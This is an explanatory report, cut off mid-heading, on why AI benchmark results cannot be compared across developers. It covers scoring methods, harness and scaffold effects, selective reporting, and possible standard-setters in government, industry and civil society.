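# Why AI benchmarking lacks a single standard, and who should set one: government, industry or civil society

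## What a benchmark score is and what a standard would fix

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and people use it to compare AI models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods. Aspen Digital, a US non-profit programme, likens benchmarks to standardised tests in a primer and explains that companies, universities and government laboratories all make them. The benchmarks discussed here mostly test large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

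When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on a set of benchmarks, called a benchmark suite. The developer chooses which benchmarks to include and how to run them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a typical example, lists 94.6% on the mathematics test AIME 2025, 74.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several other scores. Producing each score takes many steps, which are easiest to see by following a single question.

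### From one question to a percentage

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour contest of 15 problems for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, so one year's AIME makes a benchmark of 30 tasks. Po-Shen Loh's live *2026 AIME II Solutions* works through the opening problem of the second 2026 paper. The task is to add up the tenth terms of all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and include both 24 and 34. The step between terms must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10. The tenth term is 4 plus nine steps, so the total is 13 + 22 + 49 + 94 = 178.

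In the dataset this is one row, with the problem's wording and the number 178. The tester supplies the rest.

Before the model sees the problem, the tester wraps it in a prompt, the full text the model receives. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a public mathematics testing project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, uses a prompt that tells the model to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that a program can find. The tester also sets the reasoning effort, or how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at the "high" setting, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The tester also decides whether the model can use tools. A model that can run code could simply list the sequences and add them up, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare AIME scores obtained with tools to scores obtained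 without them.

The harness is the code that feeds tasks to the model and scores its answers. In Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, part of a UK government code library, the harness strips the box from the model's answer and checks whether the number matches. Even with a check this simple, evaluators can disagree about how to treat replies that run out of space before they reach an answer. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, counts every reply that hits the length limit as wrong. Balunovic and colleagues look for suspiciously short replies and, if a model produces many, may run it again through another company's servers. Both policies are defensible, but the same model could get a different score under each.

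Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next, so testers run several trials per question and average the results. Balunovic and colleagues run four trials, and SK Telecom runs eight. The average is called pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On AIME 2025, the MathArena team measured 95.0% for GPT-5, which is 114 right answers out of 120. OpenAI's own figure of 94.6% must also be an average over repeated trials, because a single trial of the 30 questions could give 93.3% (28 right) or 96.7% (29 right) but nothing in between.

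With so few questions, the margin of error is wide. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share of right answers and N the number of answers. A score of 95% on 120 answers therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about four percentage points either way. The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats four attempts at the same problem as independent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a more complex statistical model that in many cases quantifies the uncertainty more precisely.

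Pass@1 is only one way to combine trials. Suppose a model attempts the sequence problem four times and answers 178, 162, 162 and 94. Only 178 is correct; leaving out the four starting 4s gives 162. Pass@1 comes to 25%. Under majority voting, the most common answer counts, so the model scores zero. Under pass@4, one right answer in four attempts is enough, so it scores 100%. Another rule gives credit only if every attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a model with a 75% success rate per attempt gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time. That figure matters more to a business whose customers expect the same service every day than to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts.

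### Agents, and some ways a score can mislead

For longer tasks, a model acts as an agent: it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The tools, instructions and control loop around the model are the scaffold. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an example of a scaffold. Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. The vocabulary is not settled, and many writers use "harness" for both things.

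Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, for instance by rewording a prompt that the model keeps misreading. It conflicts with testing every model the same way, because a prompt that works badly on one model is poor evidence of what that model could do. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends identical scoring for every model but lets the prompt and settings depend on the purpose of the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that since August 2026 MathArena has run each model in its recommended scaffold, so GPT-6 Astra works through Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 through Claude Code.

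Elicitation can also go too far. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt while watching the score on the questions to be reported is fitting the prompt to those questions, which the Network's guide calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". The guide recommends tuning the prompt on one part of the benchmark and reporting the score on another, typically 20–30% of the items. On AIME, that would leave six to nine questions for the published score.

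Contamination means that test questions or answers were present in a model's training data. Balunovic and colleagues looked for it by comparing scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year, with scores on the new 2025 exams, using human contestants' results to adjust for any change in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 exams than expected, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%. A new contest can still be partly contaminated, since eight of the 2025 problems had already appeared online in a similar form.

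A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. If three models each get 29 or 30 of the AIME problems right, the test cannot rank them. Balunovic and colleagues expected short-answer contests to saturate, possibly as early as 2026. By October 2026, MathArena had retired its competition benchmarks and was drawing its questions from new research papers.

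Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. AIME gives credit for a correct integer, which a model can reach by spotting a pattern or trying cases. In MathArena's 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME but 38% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders marked written proofs. It scored 38% even after picking the best of its own 32 drafts for each problem. The Olympiad problems are also harder, so proof-writing does not account for the whole difference. Still, a score of 95% on AIME does not mean that a model is close to being a mathematician.

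### Three things a standard could fix

People who call for "a standard" for AI benchmarks may mean different things. A test standard is agreement on which tests to run. A protocol standard is agreement on how to run them: the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, number of trials and scoring rule. A reporting standard is agreement on what to disclose about a run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in January 2026, has much the same structure, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

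Agreement on one layer does very little to standardise the other two, as GPQA Diamond shows. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing earns 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls it a standard test for frontier models, so developers have something close to a test standard that nobody imposed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, compared how four public code libraries put these questions to a model. Only two of them prompt the model to think step by step. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the last. Two of the libraries come from OpenAI, and they differ from each other on both counts. In Epoch AI's own trials these choices made no statistically significant difference on this benchmark,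 but on tests of agents the choice of scaffold matters a great deal.

If all four libraries adopted one prompt and one temperature, GPQA Diamond would have a protocol standard. A developer could still run the test on five versions of its model and publish only the best result, or leave the benchmark out of its announcement when the score disappoints. Only a reporting rule would address this kind of selective reporting, which *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists among the main defects of current practice.

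Disclosure alone has the opposite weakness, in that it does not make scores comparable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair 500 real faults in Python software. OpenAI discloses that GPT-5's score of 74.9% comes from a fixed subset of 477 tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. Readers still cannot compare that score directly with a rival's score on all 500. Depending on the other 23 tasks, GPT-5's full score could be anywhere from about 71% to 76%.

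The layers also differ in the burden they would place on developers. A reporting standard lets a company keep its own tests and methods as long as it describes them. Under a test standard, every company's reputation depends on the same set of tasks, so every company has a reason to train towards them.

### Who might set it, and who would do the rest

Government, in this debate, means state bodies and the networks they form, including NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the ten-member International Network. Industry means AI developers and related companies. Civil society means universities, non-profits, foundations and associations that are neither state bodies nor AI developers. Some civil society groups test models, while others only want a say in how testing is done, like the civil rights groups that signed the *Comment Letter on NIST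 Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

Many organisations fit these categories badly. MathArena is a university project, which makes it part of civil society, but Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge computing resources from Google Cloud, and their rankings include Google's Gemini models. They also acknowledge money from the Swiss and Bulgarian governments. It seems most sensible to classify such a group by who controls it and to tell readers separately who funds it. Epoch AI's comparison raises the same issue on a smaller scale, because OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, paid for some of the experiments. Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

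A for-profit evaluator is harder to classify. It may be a third-party evaluator in the strict sense, testing models it did not develop, and still depend on developers for business. Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards on private questions, and Wohnig and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see how the company controls their quality. Such a firm belongs with industry, though its interests differ from those of a developer selling a model.

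Other bodies have mixed membership. PeerBench, which Wohnig and colleagues propose, would put a network of validators from several kinds of organisation in charge of its rules. The proposal comes from university researchers and people at a company, Forest AI. Such a consortium should be classified by who has the votes, so if companies can outvote everyone else, it is an industry body whatever its legal form.

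Setting a standard, running the tests and enforcing the result are separate jobs, so choosing a body also means deciding which of them it would do. In school examinations, these jobs are often divided among a board that writes the paper, teachers who supervise it and a university that decides which grades it will accept. In AI, they are less clearly assigned. NIST's draft practices are voluntary and written for the developers, deployers and third-party evaluators who run the tests. NIST has also begun to do some testing itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to enforcement, since it requires evaluations to be demonstrably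 valid and reproducible. For AIME, the Mathematical Association of America owns the problems, anyone with access to a model can run them, and nobody is responsible for correcting a developer who reports the score misleadingly.

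## How developers' reported results differ

Developers choose different benchmarks, and when they choose the same one, they often run it with different settings. Because both scores appear under the same benchmark name, a difference in settings is much harder to spot than a missing benchmark, which leaves the rival's place in the table blank.

### Different tests

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) is the most thorough count of the benchmarks developers choose to report. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark they found in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are Western, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four are Chinese.

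A total of 231 benchmarks appeared in the announcements. Of these, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 44 of the 94 announcements analysed (46.8%), so two announcements picked at random would both include it only about one time in five. The total of 94 seems to count different sizes of a model as one release. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

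Some of this variety is harmless. The study includes models that generate images, audio or video, and nobody would expect mathematics scores for those. The 63.2% figure also gives an obscure test the same weight as AIME, which readers see far more often. But the count can also understate how much reported results differ, because Baack and colleagues treated variants of a benchmark as one benchmark unless the logic of the test differed. Two developers could therefore be counted as sharing a benchmark even if they had run it under different settings.

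None of the 231 benchmarks in the study tested for bias or for resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model. But the study looked at what developers advertise and left out model cards, the more technical documents in which they usually report safety results. Developers may well have run such tests and reported them elsewhere.

Developers can list the same benchmark under different headings. LiveCodeBench is the third most popular test in the dataset. Its creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the release announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba listed it at different times under instructions, "post-training" and "text". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" sections may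 therefore be comparing a programming test with a science test.

Baack and colleagues also looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked. Industry employed 43.9% of them, universities 39.0%, non-profits 10.1% and governments 0.4%. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and used by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. For 36 benchmarks, a developer that reported its own model's score had wholly or partly written the test. A company can write a good test of its own model, but it decides what counts as success before anyone else takes part. Governments have so far written almost none of the tests that developers choose to report, which is relevant to proposals for a government test standard.

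Leading AI developers were already using different benchmarks to test for responsible behaviour in 2024. That year's AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, examined five of them, and Axios reported the findings in *Responsible AI's yardstick mess*. Three of the developers used TruthfulQA, the most widely used benchmark, which checks whether a model gives honest answers. Meta had run Llama 2 on three of the five benchmarks the Stanford team considered, and Mistral had run its 7B model on none. Nestor Maslej, the Index's editor, thought some of this could be cherry-picking but said nobody knew the reason.

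Developers can mislead readers by publishing only their favourable results, even if every number is accurate. Suppose that two models are equally good and that both developers run the same 20 benchmarks. Chance decides which model comes out ahead on each test, so each leads on about ten. If each developer publishes only its wins, each table will show a different model ahead on every test. Readers can guard against this only by seeing all 20 results. If the benchmarks behave like coin tosses, the probability that both models have at least five wins is almost 99%, so both developers could almost always publish a table of five wins. Real benchmarks overlap, and a model with a small edge in mathematics may win several at once, so lopsided splits are more common than with coin tosses.

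Real launch tables are messier than this example. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has 40 rows, 13 of which have no score for any other company's model. Claude Fable 5.1 has scores in 17 rows and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight. Another problem is that eight rows are labelled "internal", meaning that outsiders cannot run the test. But OpenAI also included tests on which its model lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its model scored 57.2% to Fable 5.1's 65.0%, and it was 4.5 points behind on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The missing scores make the comparison incomplete, but they are not proof that OpenAI hid anything.

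### One benchmark, many settings: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repairs to Python software, was for a time the main programming test in launch announcements. OpenAI and the academic creators of the original SWE-bench put it together in 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that human annotators had checked every task. Developers did not all run the same questions, even though the test and the number of questions were agreed.

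OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic also used a subset, of 489 tasks, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task needs a working copy of an old piece of software, and some copies would not run reliably on a given company's machines. Anthropic later fixed the problem and ran all 500.

Anthropic also changed other settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, Anthropic removed the planning tool and switched extended reasoning off. It seems to have kept this setup through Claude Opus 4.5, for which it averaged five trials. For Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7, it returned to five trials, now at maximum reasoning effort. A chart comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 therefore cannot separate the effect of the new model from the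 effect of reasoning.

OpenAI was more consistent, using the same 477 tasks from o3-mini in early 2025 until it retired the benchmark. In the reports that described its method, it averaged four trials. Google published few details for Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3, it averaged ten trials, apparently on the full set, and gave the model a command line, a file-handling tool and a tool for submitting its answer.

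These differences affect scores to varying degrees. Averaging over 25 trials instead of five makes a score less noisy but does not push it up or down. Tools and reasoning can change it substantially, and the effect of the number of tasks is somewhere in between. The limits on GPT-5's full score came from counting the 23 missing tasks as all failures, then as all successes. For a model that solves 382 of 477 tasks (80.1%), the same method gives limits of 382 out of 500 (76.4%) and 405 out of 500 (81.0%), so a rival with 79% on all 500 might be ahead or behind.

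The true effect is probably much smaller than those limits allow. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs. When it removed them from GPT-5 Mini's result on a public leaderboard, the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had already solved 11 of the 16, so most of them are solvable. The check covers only one model, and the 16 tasks may not all be among the 23 that OpenAI left out. Still, it suggests that the use of 477 tasks, which some people object to, is one of the less important differences.

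Repeated attempts have a larger effect. The online paper note *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* lists two scores that Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored 63.7% on the 489 tasks in the ordinary setup, and 70.3% when the scaffold generated several attempts in parallel and ranked them to choose one. The 6.6-point difference comes from extra computing and the selection method, not from a change to the model. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that the model "achieves" 70.3% accuracy on the benchmark.

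### AIME with and without help

Developers reporting AIME results differ in the tools they allow and the way they combine attempts. They don't differ in which questions they include, because AIME has a fixed set of 30 a year.

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, and 83% when the model answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted as its vote. For o3, the company reduced the number of answers from 64 to eight. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped voting and added results with tools. Each method is legitimate, but comparing the best published score for each model would mean comparing results obtained in three different ways.

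Letting only one of two models use tools can reverse their ranking. When OpenAI announced o4-mini, a small model, in April 2025, it reported scores on AIME 2025 of 92.7% without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. GPT-5, which came out four months later, scored 94.6% without tools. A reader who compared 99.5% with 94.6% would conclude that the older, smaller model was better at mathematics. OpenAI correctly warned against this comparison, but in a footnote that was easy to overlook.

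Announcements often print two AIME scores for one model, so readers can mistakenly compare one model's higher score with another's lower one. R&D World reported AIME 2024 scores of 61.3% and 80.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 83.9% and 93.3% for xAI's Grok 3. The second score in each pair comes from combining many attempts at each problem. Grok 3 leads by 22.6 points on the lower scores and 13.3 on the higher ones, but by only 3.9 when Claude's higher score is compared with Grok's lower one.

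### How a harness changes the score

A harness can change a model's score even on a multiple-choice test that involves no agents or tools. A clear early case involved MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's open model LLaMA 65B scored far lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran the model through three public harnesses. Two gave scores of 63.6% and 63.7%, and the third, which the leaderboard used, gave 48.8%.

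All three harnesses used nearly the same questions but had different ways of determining the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a harness has to turn those probabilities into a choice among A, B, C and D. The original code from the benchmark's creators compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest. HELM, a harness from Stanford, compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so the model got a question wrong if its most likely next word was not one of the letters. The leaderboard's harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

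If the right answer to a question is "B. The kidney", a model may rate B the most likely letter but rate the exact words "The kidney" less likely than the words of another option. The original code would mark the model right, while EleutherAI's version at the time would mark it wrong. Any of the three methods could serve as a standard, and none is cheating, but the choice changed the ranking. LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B, a rival open model, by almost eight points under the original code (63.6% to 55.8%) and trailed it by about four points under EleutherAI's (48.8% to 52.7%).

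For agents, the harness and scaffold determine what the model can remember, which matters far more than how the evaluator reads a multiple-choice letter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it with a deliberately plain harness. After its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8%, OpenAI objected to that harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026).

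OpenAI found two causes in the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning the model had produced before acting. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and the system summarised older material when space ran out (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

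ARC Prize then tested the next model both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used the provider's own memory features. The size of the harness effect also depended on how hard the model was thinking:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
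| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the model's score in the provider's harness, but it changes the score by as much as 45 points in the standard one, where "none" even beats "low". The model probably needed the extra thinking to make up for what the standard harness had deleted. Someone who used only that harness would conclude that the model needs a great deal of thinking to play well.

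OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had itself repeated the comparison without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but by less than the launch table suggested.

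### A common scaffold or the developer's own

ARC Prize and OpenAI wanted to measure different things in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. ARC Prize wanted to compare models using the same minimal interface. It also holds that a truly general intelligence should manage under such conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI wanted a score that reflects what customers get from ChatGPT or from Codex, its programming agent, where the memory features are always on. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which is probably the best solution when an evaluator has the resources to run both tests.

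SWE-bench's creators make a similar distinction. Their full leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make several attempts and review their own work. Their "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model in the same simple agent, which has only a command line, and they say this lets readers compare the language models themselves. A buyer choosing a finished product would look at the full leaderboard, while a researcher checking whether a new training method worked would look at "Bash Only".

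Estimates of how much the scaffold matters on SWE-bench Verified vary. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. When it upgraded its own scaffold, software environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved so much that it re-ran key models and stopped showing the old results in its main graph. Anthropic built a simple scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in describing it, said that other developers had greatly improved results by optimising the scaffold around the same model.

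Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that removing all the advanced tools from the company's programming agent, leaving Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only basic ones, changed the score very little. This result carries some weight because Verdent sells the agent and the finding does not help advertise its tools. It also fits with Epoch AI's observation that weaker models depend more on their scaffold. Verdent only simplified the tools, whereas switching scaffolds also changes the instructions and the control loop.

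A scaffold's effect on a score depends on the model, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark, but the older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent. Testing every model in the same scaffold can therefore be unfair, because the scaffold may suit one model better than another. Letting developers use their own scaffolds avoids that problem but, as Epoch AI warns, brings back the risk that they will fit the set-up to the test.

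Even with the same scaffold, a model's score can depend on how evaluators reach it. They usually send questions to a company that hosts the model, and an open model may have a dozen such hosts. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut replies off below their advertised limit. Others returned empty answers or refused requests because of heavy traffic, and Epoch AI counted those errors as failures in this experiment. One host never received the instruction about reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. The programming interface can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the generic one that most evaluators use.

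Outsiders often cannot tell why two reported scores for the same model differ. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but the same version averaged 55% across Epoch AI's 16 runs. Epoch AI could say only that the settings probably differed, because evaluators often do not publish the prompt and temperature they used.

### The releases of late 2026

Developers now disclose more than they did in 2024, and they have more to disclose. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 added a new setting, the handling of blocked questions, because its safeguards block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked questions in Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, and only a separate log entry showed the switch.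 Through the interface that most evaluators use, a blocked question produced a refusal, and the evaluator could then send the question to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

This can affect a large part of a score. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's system card, gives Fable 5 a score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and notes that 20.9% of trials used the fallback. If an evaluator had counted all of those trials as failures, the score could not have exceeded 79.1%. Neither figure is wrong, but the higher one measures the service customers pay for, in which a different model does some of the work, while the lower one would measure Fable 5 with its safeguards and no help from another model. Neither measures what the underlying model can do without safeguards, which someone worried about misuse would most like to know.

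The same problem affects the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI noted that the leaderboard's result for Fable 5.2 leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. The two models' scores therefore cover different sets of tasks, as with the 477 and 500 of SWE-bench Verified, although this time the cause was a safety policy. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback", which gives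 both the reasoning effort and the treatment of blocked questions.

A careful reader of the GPT-6 Astra table now has to keep track of many details in its footnotes. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, so the rows may come from different settings of the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer's screen and mouse, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline, and it gave Claude's scores under the official settings instead of the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic had used for Fable 5.1. On BenchCAD, it used Claude scores that reflect three modifications by Anthropic. On a health benchmark, it ran the Claude models itself and let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, GPT-6 Astra received an extra message about writing clean code, similar to the one it gets in Codex. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing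 these details, but few people who see the table will read them.

Two companies' figures for the same model can also be close. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 21.4% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation. Vellum, a company that makes AI development tools, quotes 24.7% from Anthropic's table. Vellum also quotes a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It would affect rankings only where models' scores are close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

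### Why the results diverge

The obvious explanation is that launch announcements are advertising, so companies have a financial incentive to pick the tests and settings that make their models look good. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks for marketing as well as science. Their evidence fits that conclusion, particularly the changing labels and the growing number of in-house tests. But they studied only announcements, so they could not see how developers chose their tests and settings.

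*Building on evaluation quicksand*, a 2024 article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives a less cynical explanation. Companies use benchmarks internally mainly to decide which of two training runs went better. Their engineers adjust the prompts, questions and scoring until the test separates their own models with as little noise as possible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each done this separately and ended up with different tests, and their marketing departments then publish the scores. Open-source developers have less to hide, but they have not converged either, because researchers who need full control over a test tend to write a new evaluation harness. On this account, even an entirely honest company could publish scores that can't be compared with a rival's.

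Rushed launches make this worse. If a team plans ten trials and a technical fault ruins three, it can delay the release or publish the average of the other seven. It will probably publish, because the rest of the company is ready to launch. Technical faults and launch deadlines may be the only reason for some of the changes in Anthropic's trial counts, although the company has not explained them.

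Benchmarks don't stay in use for long. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks used in 2025 had come out within the previous three years. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks in their data, only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam appear in the GPT-6 Astra table of September 2026, while AIME and SWE-bench Verified are among those missing. That table used version 1.1 of FrontierCode, and by November OpenAI was citing version 2.0. Developers have good reason to drop a test that their models have saturated, but replacing tests this often leaves little time to agree on how to run the new ones.

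Finally, developers build their products for different uses. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and more for the tasks that businesses bring to its models. A company with those priorities can reasonably put a programming test at the top of its announcement and AIME further down, but it also has a convenient explanation for a low AIME score. A reader cannot tell from the published table alone whether the company is describing an honest difference in priorities or making an excuse.

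## What goes wrong when capabilities are judged from these results

People use published scores to rank models, track the pace of progress, decide whether a model needs safeguards, and choose a model to buy or fund. Selective reporting and differences in test settings can mislead them in each of these uses, but some of the resulting mistakes do much more harm than others.

### Which model is ahead

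In May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Readers could therefore have concluded that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about two months or about eight, depending on whose results they read. The discrepancy doesn't show that DeepSeek cheated, because CAISI chose different benchmarks and belongs to a government that competes with China in AI.

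Selective reporting can make one model look far ahead when the evidence is thin. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected the best published scores in eight fields, including programming. Five of its programming benchmarks had a score for at least one of the four leading models it surveyed. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on four and Claude Opus 5 on one, SWE-bench Pro. But according to the paper, Anthropic had published no score for Opus 5 on three of the four benchmarks where GPT-5.6 Sol came first.

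Some gaps between models are large enough to hold despite these problems. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. The US models gained full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the scores compare underlying ability rather than what the public can use.

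Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 60 points at medium effort, so a large gap between scores does not by itself show a difference in capability. The Kimi K3 result is more convincing than a gap of the same size between two launch announcements, because the same evaluators tested both sides of the comparison.

### How fast models are improving

To measure progress, an evaluator has to give an old model and a new one the same chance to do well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing both the same amount of computing can still hide progress if that amount is small. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, using one scaffold. The limit for each attempt was between 5 and 30 million tokens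 (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), depending on the benchmark, and the models could keep submitting new answers.

Switching from the usual published limit to the study's limit raised scores by about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on both SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench, a medical test. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a 12-point gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

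On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off at smaller budgets, while later models' scores generally kept rising as the budget grew. Suppose an old model solves 30% of problems with a small budget and 32% with a large one, and its successor solves 40% and 60%. The measured progress is 10 points at the small budget and 28 at the large one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budgets.

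Evaluators can make the opposite mistake if they test each model with the settings that were usual at its launch. Budgets grow and scaffolds improve along with the models, so a chart of the scores makes all the gains look like improvements in the models themselves. Part of OpenAI's jump from 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from such changes in settings.

### Whether a model is dangerous

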